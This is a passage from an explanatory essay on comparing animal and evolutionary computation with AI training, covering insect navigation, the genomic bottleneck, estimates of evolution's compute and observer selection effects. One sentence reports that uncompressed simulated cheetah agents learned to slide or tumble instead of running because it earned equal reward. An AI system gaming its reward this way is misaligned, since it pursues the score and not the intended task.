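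Shor explains that the comparison is also unfair to the bee. Lee and colleagues built and trained their network to classify images, while a bee's brain also has to control flight and find its way home, among other things, and didn't evolve to match photographs. Bees also seem to need far fewer practice tasks than the network before they can handle a new one, although each bee collected about 80 rewards in training, and evolution may have given it useful knowledge.

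Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on the study, added that a bee might recognise the right picture and still fly to another one because it wanted to do something else. He guessed that a fairer comparison would reduce the gap by a factor of about 50, so the bee would use 20 times as much computation as the network.

Shor thought the result gave some support to using brains as a rough guide to how much computation AI needs, because a 1,000-fold gap isn't much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. This is a weak test, because any gap between 10-fold and 100,000-fold would be hard to count as evidence against the idea. Applying the gap directly to Cotra's forecast would have moved the median date for AI that transforms society from about 2050 to 2035, but Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

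Another commenter pointed out that the comparison covers only the computation used to make each choice. The network first had to be trained on many labelled images, while the bee needed three days of training in the maze and a brain that could already learn from it.

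## Why can an evolved rule be cheap to run and expensive to find?

A bee begins any experiment with a brain that can already control flight, find the way home and learn which sights lead to food. Part of this ability consists of evolved heuristics, which are inherited rules or circuits that produce good enough behaviour with little computation. They need little computation because they rely on regular features of the animal's surroundings, such as the direction of the sun. Finding such a rule, however, may have taken an enormous amount of computation.

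### Catching a high ball

According to one explanation, which *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* credits to Saxberg, a baseball fielder reaches a fly ball by predicting where it will land. In this account, the fielder judges the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, feeds them into an internal simulation that allows for gravity and air resistance, then runs to the landing point and waits.

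Chapman proposed a strategy that needs no prediction. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* expresses it with a single quantity:

h = height of the ball above the fielder's eye ÷ horizontal distance to the ball

Here h is the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up, so the fielder can get it from the direction of gaze alone. The rule is to run so that h rises at a steady rate. If the rise slows down, the ball will land in front and the fielder should run forward. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go overhead and the fielder should run back.

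Suppose a ball leaves the bat at 20 metres per second forwards and 20 upwards. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s² and no air resistance, it stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away. The table shows h for three fielders who stand still.

| Time | Height of ball | h at 70 m | h at 80 m | h at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
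| 3 s | 15 m | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Only the fielder at 80 metres sees h rise by the same amount each second. A fielder who keeps the rise steady by running will also meet the ball, even if wind or air resistance changes its path. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height in the formula is zero, so the ratio can still be positive only if the distance has also shrunk to zero, which means the ball has reached the fielder.

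At each step, the fielder finds how much h has changed, compares that with the previous change, and adjusts running speed, which takes about five operations. At 100 steps per second, a four-second catch takes 2,000 FLOP. A simulation with air resistance might take 20 FLOP for each hundredth of a second of flight, or 8,000 for the whole catch. Rerunning the simulation at every step, as the fielder gets a better view of the ball, would take about 1.6 million.

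By this rough count the rule uses 800 times less arithmetic, but both totals are tiny compared with the 10⁹ FLOP that EfficientNet-B2 uses to label one photograph. Finding the ball in the image would take far more computation than deciding where to run. The rule's bigger advantage is that it spares the fielder from measuring the ball's speed, its distance or the air resistance, which are hard to judge from 80 metres away.

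### Do people really use the rule?

*When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes Chapman's rule as the dominant account of how people run for balls that come straight towards them. Some researchers still prefer prediction, including Chodosh and colleagues, who argued that a player like Willie Mays looks at the ball, predicts where it will come down, runs there at full speed and waits. A fielder who did this could stop watching the ball early, whereas following Chapman's rule would require watching it continuously. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* supports the rule on this point, since fielders kept their eyes on the ball whether or not they could catch it.

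Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets raised a different objection in 2002. They measured the smallest acceleration people can see, and found that catchers generally began to run the right way while the acceleration of h was still below that threshold. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* replied that the three had assumed a flight without air resistance, which biased the test against the rule. With realistic flights, the objection was considerably weaker.

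The rule explains only part of what a fielder does. Postma and colleagues concluded that people don't use it to judge whether they can reach a ball. It also covers only running forwards and backwards. For sideways movement, researchers have suggested that fielders keep the ball at a constant bearing or keep its image moving in a straight line, though virtual reality experiments have cast doubt on the second idea.

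Delays are another problem, because a fielder's legs respond some time after the eyes see a change. *The predictive outfielder*, which tests catching under different strengths of gravity, argues that people need some prediction to cope with this delay, while the simple rules only correct errors as they appear. *Computational elements of natural vision* questions how people would choose between several rules, and describes a model that instead treats catching as a single problem of choosing the best movement based on noisy information. If that model is right, Chapman's rule may describe how fielders run but not how their brains choose each movement.

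The research on fielders also doesn't show that anyone inherits the rule. The ten-year-old girl in the earlier example couldn't catch at age one, so she must have learned at least part of the skill. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* that most of what insects do is innate, so they are a better place to look for inherited rules.

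### Finding the way home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis* can wander on journeys of up to a kilometre and then walk straight back to its nest. It does this partly by path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of its position from the distance and direction of each stretch it walks. The ant measures distance by counting its steps and by how fast the ground seems to move past. It gets its direction from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. A program can do the same with two running totals:

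x ← x + d × cos θ

y ← y + d × sin θ

Here d is the distance covered since the last update and θ is the direction of travel. An ant that walks 40 metres east and 30 metres north has totals of 40 and 30, so its nest is 50 metres away to the south-west. The ant has to remember only these two totals, however long and winding its route.

Errors in this method add up. A direction error of 3 degrees puts the ant about 5 metres off course after 100 metres. Insects therefore also remember views. In Cartwright and Collett's model of bees, the insect remembers where landmarks appear from its goal, and later moves until they appear in the same places again.

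van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*, combined the two methods in a 56-gram drone at Delft University of Technology. On the way out, the drone takes a panoramic picture every metre or two and records how far it has moved in between. On the way back, it uses path integration to fly to roughly where it took the last picture, matches the view to correct its position, and then heads for the one before.

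Most of the memory saving comes from shrinking the pictures. The drone averages each column of a 128 × 16 pixel panorama, which leaves 128 brightness values around the horizon. It then stores only the eight broadest patterns of light and dark, which take up 16 bytes. One 56-metre route took 31 pictures and 0.65 kilobytes in total. Conventional methods that build a detailed map can need hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes for a space of tens of square metres.

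The drone has 192 kilobytes of working memory and a 168-megahertz processor, with a second processor of the same type on the camera. Even if both performed one FLOP per cycle, they would provide 3.4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, less than 3 per cent of Shor's central estimate for a bee's brain. But the drone does only one of a bee's jobs, and does it less well, because it has to retrace its outward route, while an ant or a bee can take a short cut. Van Dijk and colleagues don't think their method is an accurate model of insects, which mostly use path integration and remembered views at the same time.

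A newer Delft robot, a drone, can fly straight home. Before honeybees start foraging, they make short flights around the hive to learn what the area looks like. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) had the drone do the same. During its learning flight, it collects views and uses path integration to label each one with the direction and distance home. A small neural network learns to predict these labels from the views. The drone can then fly far away, return by path integration, and use the network to correct its course once it is near home.

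The drone used a 3.4-kilobyte network to come within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. It needed a 42-kilobyte network for windy outdoor flights of 200 to 600 metres, and succeeded on 70 per cent of them. It can learn only one home, and at the largest site the researchers had to put objects on the ground as landmarks. They trained the network on a laptop for most tests.

Neither team had to discover the basic strategy, because evolution had already produced it and biologists had studied insect navigation for more than a century. The drones' small processors show that the strategy takes little computation to use, but they are not evidence of how much computation it took to find.

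### Why searching takes more than using

An animal only has to follow a rule to use it, but a search has to try many candidates and compare how well they do to find one. Suppose a circuit depends on 40 yes-or-no choices. Each design can be written in 40 bits, but there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible designs. A search that keeps partial improvements can succeed without testing them all, though it still has to run each candidate it tests.

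In evolution, a test can take a whole lifetime, and the result is little more than the number of offspring. That number doesn't reveal which connection in the brain helped. Training an artificial network by gradient descent is more informative, because each example shows how to adjust every weight. Even so, training takes far more computation than use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an older image classifier:

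Training: about 10¹⁹ FLOP

Classifying one image: about 10¹⁰ FLOP

Ratio: 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁹

The network would have to classify a billion images before running it had used as much computation as training it. Much of the difference between the computation needed for training and for a single classification comes from repetition. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, played about 4.9 million games in training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

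The ratio depends on what counts as one use. Suppose a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words), and each token takes two to three times as much computation in training as in use. Training then takes 2 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹³ times as much computation as producing one token, and 2 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰ times as much as producing an answer of 1,000 tokens. For the girl catching a ball, the earlier totals of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for ten years and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one catch give a ratio of 1.5 × 10⁸, though catching was only a small part of what she learned.

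Once a search has succeeded, copying its result takes little work. An engineer can train a model once and put the same weights on a million machines. Animals pass on the results of evolution's search by copying their genomes, however large that search was. An animal can't copy its synapses into its offspring, so anything it passes on this way has to fit in the genome.

### How much can a genome hold?

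The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can carry two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

Zador compared the genome's capacity with what it would take to list every connection in the brain. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Naming the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses therefore takes:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

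That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, or six million times if there are 10¹⁵ synapses. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. *Lost in translation* assumes only one bit per synapse and still gets 10¹⁴ bits, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. These comparisons understate the gap because they assume that the genome describes only the brain and not the rest of the body.

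The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, while a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs only 302², or about 9 × 10⁴. In principle, the worm could inherit a full wiring diagram. Mammals can't, because their genomes are too small to specify every connection in their much larger brains. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

*Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. This doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because a short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, identical every time. But given these numbers, the genome can't set each connection independently, so either the wiring is regular enough for rules to describe it, or the remaining detail comes from experience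 and chance.

Developing brains seem to use all of these. Growing axons can find their targets by chemical markers on other cells, and many regions repeat similar modules. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) notes that evolution can duplicate a module and put the copy to a new use. *The Genomic Code* (2024) emphasises chance and compares the genome to the compressed code in an image-generating program. The code captures general features, and random variation during decoding makes each result slightly different.

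Genome size isn't a fixed limit either. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. Zador suggests that a small genome may even be useful, because it favours general wiring rules over details that suited only one ancestor's circumstances.

### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador's main evidence is how soon young animals can do things. A colt can walk within hours of birth, spiders are born ready to hunt, and a squirrel can jump between trees within months. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. These animals have too little time to learn such skills the way artificial networks do. One program that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10⁷ labelled examples. A child would have to receive an answer about every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year.

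Fostering experiments separate inheritance from upbringing more directly. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by a mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Natural selection also favours animals that are competent early. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn. If their adult abilities are equal, the first species will win, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. The second can still win if learning eventually makes it more capable than the first, for example where food moves from place to place.

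Animals combine innate abilities with learning. Rats have place cells, neurons that each become active when the animal is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make a map appears to be innate. But rats still have to learn the map, and the cells form a new one in each new environment.

Zador concludes from this that an artificial network starting from random weights has to acquire both what evolution gave an animal and what the animal learned during its life. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for its training as "supervised learning".

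### Building a genome for an artificial network

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that works without training. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate the large network's weights.

Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely representing the molecules on a cell's surface. The genomic network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then repeated a cycle:

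1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genomic network to predict the resulting weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these predictions, and start again.

For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the genomic network had 1,973, 322 times fewer. After 500 cycles, the generated network got 94 per cent of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 98 per cent for ordinary training. With 1,038-fold compression, it still got 79 per cent right. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, performance fell to chance, so it depended on the pattern of connections, not just the range of their strengths.

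| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94 per cent, against 98 when fully trained |
| Colour photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76 per cent, against 89 when fully trained |
| The video game *BeamRider* | 492-fold | Nearly the fully trained score |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the fully trained level |

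The compressed versions of the cheetah also ran normally, whereas uncompressed ones often learned to slide on their backs or tumble along on their heads, which earned as much reward as running. When the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent, the compressed versions adapted faster than the uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn sliding or tumbling.

Compression didn't reduce the computation needed for the search. The digit task took 500 cycles of 10,000 images each, or five million in total. An ordinary network reached 98 per cent after about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. The extra computation is worthwhile only if many networks start from the same genome.

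The inherited weights also didn't make the networks learn faster. The networks started at a higher level but improved at the same rate as others that had reached that level by training. The inherited weights didn't always help with a new task either. A network with weights inherited for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. But compressed weights from a network trained on colour photographs helped with learning to read house numbers as much as copying all the weights did.

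The experiment is good evidence that simple rules can encode specific skills, but weaker evidence about brains, which would need roughly million-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the labels grow only slowly as a network gets larger, so a small genomic network could describe a huge one. But this only sets a minimum size for the genome, and the huge network might still not work. Their method also passes learned weights back into the genome, which real evolution can't do directly.

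Other versions make development less exact. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one in which the genome encodes a range of likely values for each weight, and each new network starts with values drawn at random from those ranges.

### The case for learning

Many AI researchers think that most abilities are learned within a lifetime. Zador names as examples Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, who argued that people learn mainly from unlabelled experience. A child can notice that objects fall when dropped, or that a face looks similar from different angles, without anyone naming them.

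The genome is clearly not the brain's only large source of information. If the retina sends the brain 20 million bits per second, as Sarpeshkar estimated, a child who is awake two-thirds of the time receives about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits in ten years. That is slightly more than Zador's figure for listing every connection, and hundreds of thousands of times what the genome can hold. Much of this input is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it ends up in the synapses.

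The genomic bottleneck can support this view. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that learning has to supply what the genome can't specify, and predicts that animals under tighter genetic limits will depend more on experience after birth. Humans seem to fit the prediction, because our genome is about average size for a mammal but has to build an unusually large brain, and we have a very long childhood. This is only one case, though, and a long childhood could have other causes.

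Progress in AI since 2019 has also strengthened the case for learning. Zador wrote that year that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's abilities in language. Language models have since learned to converse and write programs, mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. But they are trained on far more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't show that children learn language without inherited help.

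Counting bits can't settle whether inheritance or learning matters more, because a few inherited bits can matter more than many learned ones. A rule that makes a young animal watch faces, or fly in loops around its hive, takes little information to specify but determines what the animal will learn next. The balance probably differs between species, with spiders relying mostly on inherited rules and people mostly on learning.

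How much of people's ability is inherited affects which biological computation to compare with AI training. If people learn most of what they know with a simple, general method, the computation in one childhood is a reasonable comparison. If they depend heavily on inherited circuits, training a network from random weights also has to replace some of evolution's search.

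## How much computation did evolution use, and must engineers repeat it?

Evolution produced today's animals through a search that has run for hundreds of millions of years. Published estimates of the computation this search used range from about 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP, mainly because people disagree about what to count. They also disagree about whether engineers would need as much.

### Counting worms

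The most influential estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train such a system, and evolution was one of several biological processes she used for comparison. Her formula is:

search cost = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal

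Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. For the number of animals she used nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time, and she took 10²¹. She allowed each worm 10⁴ FLOP/s, based on the roughly 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. The total is then:

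10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

NVIDIA's data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips would need about 20 trillion years to do this much arithmetic at its 16-bit peak.

Cotra concluded that the average ancestor over the whole period was probably tiny, which is why worms can represent evolution. Today's seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as all the nematodes. But *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before agriculture at fewer than ten million, whose brains would have performed only a thousandth as much as the worms.

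### How firm are the three numbers?

The length of time is the most reliable input to the estimate. Using a billion years instead of 600 million would less than double the total, while the range for the number of nematodes changes it by a factor of ten in either direction.

The computation per worm is much less certain. Cotra's figure is a little over one FLOP/s per synapse, with nothing added for the neurons. The earlier estimates for the same worm were much higher, at 3 × 10⁶ FLOP/s if you count spikes and 7 × 10⁷ if you update every synapse each millisecond. Using them raises evolution's estimated total to between 3 × 10⁴³ and 7 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

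Shulman and Bostrom estimated evolution's computation by counting neurons. They started with 10¹⁹ insects and gave each one about 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. They knew this was generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. If a simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s, simulating them all for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

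The paper itself gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, which is easy to mistake for a total. It is the speed in FLOP/s that a computer would need to repeat the whole process in one year. The lower end also seems to be a slip. The least detailed neuron model they considered takes about one FLOP/s, so the calculation should be:

10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10⁹ (a billion years in one year) = 10³⁴ FLOP/s

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so running for a year at the corrected range of speeds would take 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Nearly all of this range comes from the choice of neuron model.

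Another problem is that most of the animals in these counts were not our ancestors. The roboticist Alan Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* shows how much this matters. For a lower limit, he counted only the populations that led to humans, from single-celled organisms through early vertebrates and mammals to hominids. He guessed, for example, that 10,000 ancestors were alive at a time during the mammal stage. He estimated that these populations used about 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), roughly 15 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. For an upper limit, he estimated all the energy ever captured by photosynthesis at 5.7 × 10¹² exajoules, about 700 million times as much.

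The same choice would greatly change a total in FLOP. If 10,000 of our ancestors were alive at any one time, each with a brain like a mouse's running at about 10¹² FLOP/s, they would have performed only 10³² FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. That is a billionth of Cotra's figure. But our ancestors ate, fled from and competed with other species that were also evolving. Winfield thinks it is almost certainly impossible to work out how much of life on Earth was necessary for humans to evolve.

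### The cost of surroundings

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that a program that reran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their neurons, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. He didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. It might be as simple as the video game *Minecraft*, which runs on hardware that performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or it might be the whole Earth, at the level of detail that scientists use to simulate the atmosphere.

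Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated totals from these suggestions. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the *Minecraft* hardware would perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a computer that has simulated the global atmosphere would perform 4 × 10²⁹. Both totals are negligible compared with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

These totals are probably far too low for Sempere's purpose, because they cover only one world and leave out details that matter to a worm. A weather model, for example, doesn't include the bacteria that a nematode eats or the soil it crawls through. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own patch of ground, and each patch took as much computation as *Minecraft*, simulating the surroundings would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 50 million times Cotra's total for neurons. Cotra expected that when engineers train an AI model, running the environment would take much less computation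 than running the model. This is plausible for a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but not for a worm, which uses only 10⁴ FLOP/s.

Experiments with simulated robots also suggest that simulating an environment takes a lot of computation. Winfield describes a typical project that evolves a controller of about 100 artificial neurons. A workstation tests 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations, which takes about ten hours and nine million joules. A controller this small needs very little arithmetic, so most of the computation presumably goes into simulating the robots' bodies and the physics around them. Per hour, simulating each robot takes about 2,000 times as much energy as a real one-milligram animal uses.

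Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thought that a rerun of evolution would also need a way to connect brains to the world, such as simulated sense organs and muscles, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Lin didn't estimate how much computation either would take, but suggested that the amount needed to try every possible design would set an upper limit.

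That limit would be too high to be useful. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ trials could test every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, and a human genome can hold billions. Evolution must have found brains by building on partial successes, so the computation it needed depends on how often small changes lead to better designs, which nobody knows how to measure.

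### Counting sunlight and atoms

Another approach avoids counting animals. Ege Erdil, as Ahuja and Schmidt report, treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by the sun. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year and radiates nearly the same amount into space, which has a temperature of about 3 kelvins. At that temperature, Landauer's principle allows about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this figure in four steps:

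- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the Landauer minimum.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy goes into evolution.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy as at 3 kelvins.

Together these reductions leave between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil used 10³⁶, which gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, though some later accounts give her estimate as 10⁴⁵.

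Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer minimum with the energy people use per FLOP. To estimate this, they divided the power used by the human brain, or by the whole body, by the brain's estimated FLOP/s. Their published summary gives upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP based on the brain's energy use and 2 × 10⁴⁰ based on the whole body's. Their best guesses were about a thousand times lower.

It's hard to see why this change should lower the estimate so much. A 20-watt brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP. Erdil's steps imply between 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3 × 10⁻¹³, so he already assumed an efficiency close to the brain's. At the brain's efficiency, a billion years of sunlight would power about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Even if only a thousandth of that sunlight went into evolution, it would power 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. The lower limits must therefore depend on other assumptions in their model,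 and 2 × 10⁴⁰ isn't a firm ceiling.

The highest estimate counts atoms. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger who writes as Meanderingmoose argues that there is no reason to count only neurons. It makes sense to count the brain's computation when a child learns, because changes in the brain make the child more capable, but evolution improves DNA. An animal's neurons affect its DNA's success only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, and its heart, its gut and the weather affect it in the same way.

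Meanderingmoose therefore suggested simulating molecules, allowing one FLOP per second for each atom, with 10²⁸ atoms in a person, 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The post gives 10⁷⁰, but its factors multiply to 10⁶⁰.) One FLOP per second is much too little to simulate an atom that interacts with its neighbours, and the factor of a million is arbitrary. The result is best read as a reminder that engineers who copied evolution atom by atom would have to calculate the physics, which nature never had to do.

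| Source | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, converted at the human body's efficiency | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Neurons, with worms as the typical animal | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10²⁵ neurons, with a simple model of each | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Erdil | Sunlight, converted by Landauer's principle with reductions | 10⁴⁵ |
| Meanderingmoose | Atoms in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

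Cotra acknowledged she had spent less time on this estimate than on her others. She also thought it might be too low because it leaves out the forerunners of neurons and because simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons.

### Would the same amount be enough for engineers?

Forecasters care about these totals because they might set an upper limit on what engineers need. The argument runs as follows:

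1. Natural selection produced human intelligence on Earth.
2. It didn't need extraordinary luck, so a similar search would probably succeed again.
3. Engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection.
4. So, with as much computation as evolution used, engineers could produce human-level AI.

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers made early versions of this argument. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people managed it. Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that 2020 methods could produce transformative AI with roughly as much computation as evolution used, or less.

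The third premise is plausible because engineers can plan. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things people have mastered that are hard for evolution. But evolution is better at some things. Cotra cites a brief comparison by Christiano in which human-made devices typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. This compares finished products, not the searches that found them, so it's only weak evidence against the premise.

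The premise also depends on what the total computation includes. If engineers have to simulate the environment, a total that covers only neurons leaves out computation that a rerun of evolution would need. Using robots in the real world would avoid this extra computation, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that such a rerun might take millions of years.

### The problem of luck

The second premise is harder to defend, even though evolution did succeed. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. Either most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, any people who exist would see that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved.

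Shulman uses biological sonar, which bats and dolphins have, to explain the difference. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it isn't very hard. The presence of intelligence on Earth isn't similar evidence, because any observers would find intelligence on their own planet, however hard it was to evolve.

If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, an engineer who reruns it once will almost certainly fail, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would be much too low an upper limit on the computation needed.

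### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main rules with a coin toss. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

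Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and heads has a probability of one half.

The rules give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-indication, a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers, so we should be almost certain that we live in one. In the example with one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, easy evolution becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, which would outweigh any biological evidence. People appeared late in the Earth's history and we see no sign of aliens, which limits how easy it can be, but the second premise still holds.

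Many people find this argument too quick, because it reaches a biological conclusion from hardly any biological evidence. The rule also has other strange results. For example, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Under self-sampling, by contrast, our existence is no indication of how hard intelligence was to evolve, so we need evidence that the selection effect can't distort.

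### Octopuses and crows

Abilities that evolved more than once are one source of such evidence. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors took every necessary step, but other animals need not have taken similar steps separately.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem comparable to apes in several other abilities.

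So once simple nervous systems existed, evolution on Earth could produce complex learning and tool use several times. This makes it unlikely that those abilities needed extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution:

- An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never develop into a human-like one, just as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence.
- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so the luck may have come earlier. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor.
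- Only one lineage has reached human-level intelligence. The last step may therefore have been very unlikely, although the first species to take it may also have prevented others from doing so, since people have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user.

### Clues from timing

The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and will probably become too hot for life in a little over a billion years, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this is evidence against intelligence being easy to evolve. The typical time for evolving intelligence has no obvious reason to be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like the Earth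 become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

Timing can also limit how many very unlikely steps there were. In Carter's model, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish in the first four-fifths of the available time is then:

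0.8ⁿ

This probability is 51 per cent with three hard steps, 21 per cent with seven (which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson), about 1 per cent with 20, and about 2 in 10 billion with 100. Our own timing would be very surprising if there were dozens of hard steps, and Shulman suggests that there were probably no more than seven.

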